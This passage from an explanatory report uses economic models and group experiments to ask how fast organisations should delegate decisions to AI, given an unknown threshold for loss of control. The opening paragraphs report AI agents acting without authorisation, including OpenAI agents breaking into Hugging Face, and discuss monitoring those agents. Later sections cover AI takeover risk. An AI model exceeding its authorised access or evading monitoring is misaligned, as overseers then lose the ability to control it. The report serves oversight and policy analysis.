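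*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's catalogue covering several companies, lists 44 cases, and in none of them did an agent take effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught all 44 if someone had applied it. But METR relied mostly on public reports and warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

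None of these incidents shows that people have crossed a threshold for gradual loss of control. OpenAI began stopping the test runs after the July alert, rebuilt its safeguards and delayed some training, so people could still intervene at that point. The incidents involved agents that did things nobody had authorised, but people could also lose control gradually through AI systems that do exactly what their users ask. Monitoring for disobedience would not detect this.

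## Choosing between waiting to learn and learning by use

In the basic model, the ministry can learn about higher levels of delegation only by moving up to them, so pausing before the next step just postpones the gain. A pause is more useful if people can learn about those levels before reaching them. For example, researchers might work out how much expertise a ministry needs to overrule an AI, or find better ways to check the AI's decisions. How much the ministry should delegate in the meantime depends on whether such knowledge can be gained by waiting or only by delegating more.

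### What the chance of a discovery is worth

Suppose researchers have a 5 per cent chance each year of locating the threshold. Once they succeed, the ministry can safely delegate up to the threshold, or hand over everything if no threshold lies within reach. In the running example, a ministry that knew the threshold's location from the start could expect 41.7 units, compared with 18.6 for one that did not.

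Waiting for the discovery delays each gain but removes the danger of obtaining it. If ν is the yearly chance of discovery and ρ is the discount rate, a gain that arrives only on discovery is worth ν/(ν + ρ) of the same gain today. Stepping now is better by only the remaining fraction, so the ministry should take a step before the discovery only if

ρ/(ν + ρ) × g(Q) > h(Q)L.

If ν, the yearly chance of discovery, is 5 per cent and ρ is 3 per cent, the fraction on the left is 0.375. The first step must then return 80 per unit of delegation instead of 30, and the ministry should stop and wait at 0.140 instead of going to 0.578. If the chance of discovery were above 7 per cent a year, the ministry should not begin until the researchers had finished. Even a 2 per cent chance lowers the stopping level to 0.382, which is the same effect as raising L from 60 to 100.

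These figures overstate the case for waiting, because real research would probably narrow the range of possible thresholds without locating the threshold exactly. They also depend on researchers making progress whether or not anyone delegates more to AI, and economists disagree about whether they would.

### The case for gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn about the danger only as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as disinformation that damages democracy. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so it is best to start with the least dangerous sectors and add others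 as confidence grows.

In the numerical example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to 8.4 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

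It should take almost 60 years if the difference is 1.8 points. Faster growth lengthens the time, even though it makes the technology more valuable, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage. When benefits grow quickly, a short delay also gives up little compared with all the benefits still to come. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

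Solving the paper's adoption rule for the slower-growing case gives no adoption for the first 18 years, then adoption in 29 per cent of sectors by year 30 and 78 per cent by year 40. The long wait depends partly on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. If it started out 50 per cent better, 12 per cent of sectors should adopt it immediately and all of them within about 29 years.

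In this model, adoption determines only how many sectors are exposed to the disaster. It doesn't cause the disaster or affect when it comes, and people would learn just as fast if nobody adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make these assumptions partly for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, or increase the risk.

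### The case for faster adoption

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans 2025) makes the opposite assumption, that harms show up only when people use AI. The draft version (Gans 2024) describes a planner who chooses how much of the economy should adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so only full adoption is certain to reveal whether AI is harmful.

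Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 3 if AI is harmful, and the second period counts 90 per cent as much as the first. The table shows how much the planner should adopt in the first period. In the "laboratory" columns, researchers have a 60 per cent chance of detecting the harm without any adoption, which is how Gans represents Acemoglu and Lensman's kind of learning. The figures are calculated directly from the draft's payoffs because two of its formulas contain algebra errors.

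| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Use, reversible | Use, irreversible | Laboratory, reversible | Laboratory, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 0 |
| 35% | 0 | 1 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |

A planner who thinks the chance of harm is 35 per cent would not adopt AI if she had nothing to learn, because she would expect a small loss. If she can reverse adoption and learn about the harm from it, she should adopt fully. She expects to lose 0.05 in the first period, but she can then withdraw if the harm appears and continue if it does not. That option is worth 0.585. With these payoffs, full adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 49 per cent.

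This argument is weaker when adoption is irreversible, but it still applies. The same pessimistic planner should then adopt AI in 46 per cent of the economy, which is more than if there were nothing to learn. That is enough to have a fair chance of finding the harm without committing the whole economy. A more optimistic planner, who would have adopted AI fully if there were nothing to learn, should adopt it in only 78 per cent.

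In both irreversible columns for the optimist, the planner has the same beliefs, benefits and possible damage, and cannot undo adoption. She should adopt 78 per cent if she learns from use and nothing if she learns from a laboratory, so the disagreement comes from how she learns. The strength of Gans's case for speed then depends on whether adoption can be reversed.

### What delegation can teach

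The table below makes the same comparison for the running example. When researchers learn with time, they discover the threshold at a rate of 5 per cent a year. When they learn only through use, the rate is a tenth of Q, the share of decisions delegated, so it reaches 5 per cent a year when Q is one half. The stopping level is the value of Q at which the ministry should stop delegating more decisions and wait for the discovery.

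| How people learn | Stopping level, L = 60 | Expected value | Stopping level, L = 200 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only by stepping further | 0.578 | 18.6 | 0 | 0 |
| With time | 0.140 | 26.6 | 0 | 26.0 |
| Through use | 0.387 | 24.3 | 0.139 | 7.8 |

The last row reproduces Gans's pattern. When L is 60, the prospect of learning makes the ministry stop earlier, but still much later than it would if knowledge came with time. When L is 200, the ministry should not start at all without that prospect, but with it should go to 0.139 to learn. It would accept a 7 per cent chance of crossing the threshold for a plan worth 7.8 units. If research could provide the same knowledge without delegation, waiting for it would be worth 26.0 units.

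The ministry can answer some questions before it delegates widely. It can measure how often the AI makes mistakes by testing it on old claims, without delegating anything, and it can test in a few offices whether caseworkers can take the work back. But Gans points out that laboratory studies can identify only the direct effects of AI, and may miss what happens once many people change their behaviour in response to it. Kulveit and colleagues describe one such effect, in which losses of influence reinforce each other. The evidence most relevant to a threshold for the whole of society may therefore appear only after delegation is widespread, when it is hardest to reverse.

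In the newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) says that the unintended consequences of AI are likely to be difficult to reverse, and recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. This advice is more cautious than his model's result for reversible adoption. But small experiments would reveal little under the model's assumption about learning, by which a trial covering 5 per cent of the economy has only a 5 per cent chance of revealing a real harm. If nothing went wrong, a planner who initially put the chance of harm at 25 per cent would lower that estimate only to 24 per cent.

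The designers of a small trial can learn much more by looking for the harm than by waiting for it to appear. The ministry could give trial offices deliberately wrong AI decisions and count how many the staff catch, or order an office to change the AI's rules and see whether the office can do it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a two-stage policy. The regulator first either allows immediate release or requires a restricted trial, then uses the results of any trial to decide whether to release the AI or withdraw it. They find that a tax on harm is not enough, partly because the regulator cannot observe what developers expect the risks to be.

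*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar case for firms. A firm that only waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. A pilot lets it learn this without fully committing. The argument applies to the ministry only while its pilot stops short of commitment. If the trial offices dismiss their caseworkers to pay for the software, the ministry has started to commit itself before seeing the results.

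### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator may not know whether people learn more from time or from use, and the firms it regulates may know more than it does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a rule that works well despite this. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and people may learn which from its expansion, from the passage of time or from both. A firm cannot reduce its scale once it has expanded. The firm is more willing to gamble than society is, because it captures a larger share of the gains or bears a smaller share of the harm.

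They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology that can rise over time and depends on what the regulator has learned. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast she would expand the technology if she ran it herself, using only her own information. The firm may expand at this pace or more slowly, and pays nothing extra below the cap. No other rule gives society a better expected result in the worst case, across all the ways the firm might learn and all the attitudes to risk that the model allows.

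If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the cap can give society the same result as the regulator's own plan. If the firm knows more, it might go more slowly, but because it is less cautious than society, anything that persuades it to hold back would also have persuaded a well-informed regulator. The firm's extra knowledge therefore cannot leave society worse off than under the regulator's own plan. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the cap is the only such rule that the regulator would never later want to replace.

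Parliament could cap the benefits ministry's delegation at 0.1 in the first year and raise the cap after each successful withdrawal test. A timetable fixed in advance would not be adaptive, since it would raise the cap whatever the tests found. Because the cap limits only the level of delegation, a ministry that stayed at 0 for three years could then jump straight to the current cap. If rapid change is itself dangerous, parliament would also need to limit each year's increase.

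The guarantee covers only the firm's information and attitudes, so the regulator can still set the cap badly if her own beliefs about the danger are wrong. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the choice of the cap, and how to enforce it, to democratic debate. In June 2026 they judged that the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month, though that does not show that a pause in 2023 would have been right.

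### What a year of safety research might buy

Waiting can also make the next step safer, if people use the time to develop protection. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines a regulator who wants to make two promises about advanced AI. The first is that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling. The second is that AI will reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so that a rival does not take the lead. Whether she can keep both depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured.

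The numbers come mainly from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group supposes that AI will take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75 per cent, which careful regulation could reduce to about 40 per cent. If the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up. The group offers the speed and risk figures as examples and says it is highly uncertain about both.

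*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the 40 per cent figure as the result of a 12-month pause, and infers that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later risk. Under its main policy, a company uses all of its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows the development path it would have followed at full speed. Because computing power quadruples in that year, development then needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research.

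This policy can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as inferred. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed with the inferred productivity. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first 30 months. If productivity is below 57 per cent of the inferred figure, no policy can keep both promises. Between 57 and 69 per cent, the model does not determine whether any policy can.

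These results are calculated from the AI Futures Project's judgments and depend heavily on the assumption that early research keeps protecting later models. If half the knowledge from that research became useless as AI advanced, even the inferred productivity would not be enough for the main policy. If safety research achieved nothing, one of the proposed limits on computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because part of the danger is a state hazard, which grows with time.

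The catastrophe in this model is a loss of control to misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Gradual delegation is a different problem, because research that makes AI more obedient would not preserve the caseworkers' skills or the ministry's reasons to listen to claimants. An assessor should therefore not use either the 75 or the 8 per cent as a probability of gradual loss of control.

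The ministry can still ask how much protection each month of its own pauses provides. A year spent training caseworkers and improving appeals might lower both the hazard and L, while an idle one might lower neither. The best time to pause may also be partway through. In the model, an early pause is best if research is equally productive throughout and its results last. If research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge fades, the best pause starts in the tenth month. Similarly, the ministry might learn most by letting the AI draft decisions, then pausing before any of them take effect without review, because its staff would have a working system to test.

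### What delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that delay can lead to avoidable deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than humans might cure most of the diseases that kill them. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people can expect to live another 40 years without such an AI and 1,400 years with it if they survive its launch, launching it immediately increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

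That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for progress in safety, some delay is often best. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months when the initial risk is 20 per cent and 9.4 years when it is 50 per cent. If safety work makes no progress, waiting is pointless unless the risk is so high that people should never launch. He suggests that under many assumptions it would be best to develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment.

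Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, though future generations would lose most from a permanent mistake. His argument is also about delaying AI development, and people can delay handing over authority without delaying development. Researchers could use AI to look for cures while people continued to decide benefit claims. The argument applies to delegation only where people must give up control to get the benefit, for example if human review made a life-saving service too slow.

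The ministry's own delays also cause losses. In the running example, postponing the plan worth 18.6 units for a year reduces its value by about 0.5 units at a discount rate of 3 per cent. That figure is an average, and delay affects claimants unequally. Some will have died or lost their homes before a faster service arrives. An assessor should count these losses in the marginal gain, because otherwise a pause may seem harmless even when it has visible victims.

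Restrictions can also be hard to undo. Sims and Finnoff (2016) explain in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that irreversible environmental damage is a reason to act sooner, but policy spending that cannot be recovered is a reason to wait. The second effect is often larger, and they examine how an uncertain tipping point changes the balance.

Suppose the ministry is at 0.6 and its offices will move to 0.7 on their own unless it sets up an inspectorate. With L at 60, that step has an expected loss of 4.3 units and a gain of 3.5, so preventing it is worth 0.8 units. But the inspectorate would cost 4 units that the ministry could never recover. The ministry should therefore wait, even though the step is not worth taking, and set up the inspectorate later if new evidence shows that the danger is greater. If L were 200, preventing the step would be worth 10.8 units, and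 the ministry should set up the inspectorate now.

Lifting a restriction can also be dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to very rapid AI progress if the agreement collapsed. Similarly, after a long ban on delegation, ministries might delegate in one month what they would otherwise have delegated over five years, and go far past a threshold before noticing any harm. The ministry can reduce both problems by hiring inspectors who could do other work if they are not needed, and by raising a limit in stages instead of removing it all at once.

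## Acting when others can also cross the threshold

The calculations so far have mostly assumed one planner who takes every step, keeps every gain and suffers the whole loss. But if the benefits ministry helps push the country past a point of no return, people who never dealt with the ministry lose too. The ministry could also stop at the right level and still lose control because other ministries went further.

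### Keeping the gain and sharing the loss

Suppose a ministry keeps the whole gain from each step but bears only a third of the loss from crossing the threshold. With L at 60 and U at 2, it acts as if L were 20, so it stops at 0.829 instead of 0.578. Its officials may have calculated correctly for the ministry, but they left out the two-thirds of the loss that falls on other people.

Suppose that three identical ministries are delegating and that Q is their average level. When all three are at 0.578, a ministry that delegates more gains 42 per unit of Q. Its own expected loss is 14, and the other two ministries together bear another 28. It would therefore raise its level to 0.85 even if the others stayed at 0.578. If each ministry decides for itself, all three end up at 0.829, where each can expect 5.3 units, compared with 6.2 if they had all stopped at 0.578. This is a prisoners' dilemma,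 because each ministry does better by delegating more, even though all would do better if none did.

The table shows what happens when more organisations share the gains and the loss equally.

| Number of organisations | Stopping level, L = 60 | Expected value to all | Stopping level, L = 200 | Expected value to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.578 | 18.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.758 | 17.2 | 0.382 | −10.0 |
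| 3 | 0.829 | 16.0 | 0.543 | −19.4 |
| 10 | 0.943 | 13.3 | 0.829 | −42.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 11.7 | 0.998 | −58.1 |

When L is 60, sharing the loss loses part of the benefit of delegation. When L is 200, a single planner would not delegate at all, but ten organisations would go most of the way to full delegation and expect to be much worse off as a result.

### What groups do in the laboratory

People do not always act as selfishly as this calculation assumes, so economists have tested how groups behave near a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target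 and pledged individual contributions, but neither the target nor the pledges were binding.

When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached the target. All ten did so when the target was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the average group bought only 77 chips. Of the 20 groups that did not know the target, 16 were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of it.

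*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), a follow-up with 500 students, varied the width of the range. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the target lies in a range of ten chips, buying one more chip lowers the chance of the €15 loss by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is twenty chips wide, buying one more is worth only €0.75. Selfish players should therefore stop cooperating once the range is wider than 15.8 chips, although the whole group would still gain from buying more.

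| Where the target could be | Value to the buyer of the lower risk from one more chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | – | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down close to the predicted point. But the results in the top and bottom rows exactly match the 2012 results, which suggests that Barrett and Dannenberg reused the same groups, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence about those cases.

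Better information about a threshold may help if it is precise enough. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six contribute money toward a target over ten rounds. The target was either $120 or an unknown amount between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups with an unknown target unexpectedly learned that it was within 30 per cent of $120, and others that it was within 10 per cent. The vaguer warning made no significant difference. Groups given the more precise warning contributed $124 on average, compared with $101 without a warning, and seven of ten gave at least $120, compared with three of ten. Of these two differences, only the one in average contributions was statistically significant.

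The groups without a warning still cooperated. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that the best total for such a group was about $107, and that selfish players would have given about $11. The groups came close to the best total, but the range of possible thresholds was so wide that they had a worse than even chance of avoiding the loss. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people cooperated more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was none.

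In all these games, a group that does nothing is almost certain to suffer the loss. Delegation is more like a game in which people are safe until they take too much. Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter (2022), in *Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty*, ran such a game with 318 students. Groups of six claimed tokens from a shared account, and if their claims exceeded a limit, everyone got nothing. When the students could not talk to each other, groups exceeded a known limit of 100 in 23 per cent of rounds, compared with 62 per cent when the limit was equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150.

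Some of that increase was unavoidable, because a group that claimed 100, the best total for risk-neutral players, would still exceed the limit a third of the time. A better measure of excess is the share of rounds in which groups claimed more than 100. Letting players exchange messages for 90 seconds before each round cut that share from 73 per cent to 35 per cent, even though they learned nothing new about the limit.

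### When fear of the threshold is enough

In Diekert's model, a single manager tests a limit at most once. Diekert also finds that when several selfish users share the resource, fear of an unknown threshold can make them behave exactly as one careful planner would. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning no user could do better by changing course alone.

Whether users who share a resource act as cautiously as a single manager depends on how much use they already know to be safe. In one numerical example, a single manager should not increase use if the known safe level is 0.385 or higher, but ten users will hold back only if it is about 0.64 or higher. If they start at 0.7, each has enough to lose that they all hold back, as the single manager would. If they start at 0.4, they increase use to 0.83 in one step, with a 72 per cent chance of destroying the resource. If they start below 0.2, the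 only equilibrium is to use it all up at once.

Similarly, in the running example, three ministries that have safely reached 0.85 have no reason to go further, and neither would a single planner at that level. Fear of the threshold keeps the ministries from taking further risk, but it would not have stopped them from going past 0.578 on the way up.

The cautious equilibrium also depends on trust. If users expect everyone else to take as much as possible, each does the same, because one user's restraint would not save the resource. Diekert finds that caution is fairly robust in his example. For a wide range of safe starting levels, a user does better by being careful even if there is a 50% chance that all nine others will not be.

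This result differs from Barrett and Dannenberg's for two main reasons. First, Diekert's users start at a level they know to be safe, so they can avoid disaster by not taking more, whereas the students had to pay to avoid it. Second, his users expect to benefit from the resource for many periods and would lose all those future benefits if they caused a collapse, while each student made one decision and could lose only €15. Diekert's users are also identical and can see whether the current total is safe.

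None of these experiments tests his result directly, because none combines a safe start, repeated decisions and a threshold in an unknown place. The closest is a fishing game in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020), played for 16 rounds by 256 fishers in Colombia who could talk to each other. They caught less when a climate event might slow the recovery of the fish, and their cooperation did not break down. But the danger always began when fewer than 28 fish were left, so the fishers were unsure whether the event would happen rather than where the threshold was.

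### Two AI companies and a rising safety level

AI companies may focus more on their rivals than on any threshold. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower frontier AI progress so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two companies that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily.

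In the model, a safety level rises at a steady speed, but more slowly than the companies could advance. While the leading company is above that level, a disaster may strike and permanently end both companies' profits. The companies can race, always advancing at full speed, or pace themselves, rising together with the safety level.

Suppose the safety level rises at half the companies' full speed and the hazard is the same at any distance above it. At full speed, a company's own progress increases its profits by 30 per cent a year, and its rival's progress reduces them by 20 per cent. Profits therefore grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and by 5 per cent if both pace. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem then gives three cases:

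- If the hazard is below 5 per cent a year, only racing is an equilibrium, because the extra growth is worth more than the risk.
- If it is between 5 and 15 per cent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The companies would do better by pacing, but a company that expects its rival to race will race too. Slowing down would cost it 15 percentage points of growth.
- If it is above 15 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Even a leader that expects its rival to race would gain by slowing down until the rival caught up.

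Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the safety level rose at four-fifths of full speed, the middle range would run from 2 to 6 per cent. Pacing is harder to start late because companies already far above the safety level would have to wait too long for it to catch up, so they keep racing.

Hidden capabilities also make pacing harder, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the example, with a discount rate of 15 per cent and a hazard of 6 per cent a year, pacing can last only if companies find out about each other's progress within about a year. With a hazard of 8 per cent, they have about three years. Below 5 per cent, pacing is not an equilibrium however quickly they find out. Outside evaluators such as METR could help companies find out sooner by reporting on models before release.

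The companies in this model always know where the safety level is, and it moves, so the model does not test how they would behave near a fixed threshold at an unknown level. Uncertainty would probably make pacing harder, since companies could disagree about whether either of them had gone too far. The disaster in the model also ends both companies' profits, which gives them a strong reason to avoid it, whereas gradual loss of control might not affect profits for years.

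### Whether holding back reduces the risk

Other models differ on whether a worse disaster would make rivals more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which the first to deploy a very powerful AI wins almost everything, and a catastrophe harms both sides equally, whoever causes it. Because a player faces the same catastrophe whether it goes first or second, the size of the catastrophe cancels out of that choice, and a larger one does not deter either player from going first.

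In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about two states choosing between racing and pausing. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, which a pause reduces. If the states consider losing control bad enough compared with losing the race, each has a selfish reason to pause. For some values, though, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

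The main difference is whether a player who holds back makes everyone safer. If a ministry expects another office to take the same step immediately after the ministry refuses, it has no reason to count L and would delegate everything. If its refusal does keep Q lower, its share of L still matters. An official who says "someone else will do it anyway" should therefore have to show that someone else would, and how soon.

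Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, or sharing the winner's prize. In the running example, a charge of 28 per unit of Q would make each of the three ministries stop at 0.578, because each would then pay for the risk it imposes on the other two. The government should collect the charge before a ministry takes the step, because after a real loss of control there may be no court able to make anyone pay.

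### Many small steps and no view of the total

Delegation across a whole society involves thousands of organisations. With 1,000 equal ones, each bears so little of the loss that they raise delegation to 0.999, almost as if there were no threshold. If they have safely reached 0.5 and each hands over another tenth of its decisions this year, each organisation's step alone has less than a one in ten thousand chance of crossing the threshold, but all the steps together have a 6.7 per cent chance.

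The conditions that support caution in the smaller models are also missing when a thousand organisations delegate work to AI. Diekert's users know that their current total is safe, but a benefits office knows only how much it has itself delegated. Fudenberg and Koh's companies hold back partly because a rival would respond if they sped up. Nobody would notice if one office among a thousand delegated more, and the others could hardly threaten to delegate everything in response. Talking helped groups of six in the laboratory, but a thousand organisations cannot reach an agreement in a short conversation.

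Someone therefore has to add up how much all organisations delegate to AI. Regulators could require every organisation to report how many consequential decisions take effect without human review. AI suppliers could provide much of this information, since a few of them may serve most organisations. But they profit from further delegation, so someone independent should check their figures. Even a rough total would let a government set a limit for everyone and notice when many small increases in delegation add up to a large one, though it would not reveal where the threshold is.

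A total does not give any single office a reason to stop, so the government would also need to change what each office gains by continuing. Barrett and Dannenberg point to two treaties that changed countries' incentives in this way. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that did not join. The MARPOL treaty reduced oil pollution from ships by setting technical standards for tankers, which became more worthwhile to adopt as more countries adopted them.

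A similar standard for AI might require that people be able to reverse every consequential decision and that each office regularly show it can work without its AI system. If courts, insurers and large public buyers accepted only systems that met the standard, most suppliers would have a commercial reason to meet it, even if nobody knew where the threshold was.

Not every threshold needs collective action of this kind. If an office might lose the ability to do its own work, and most of the harm would fall on the office and the people it serves, its managers can use the calculation for a single planner, provided they count the harm to those people. The case for outside limits is strongest where many organisations depend on the same few systems, because one organisation can then lose control through steps that others took.
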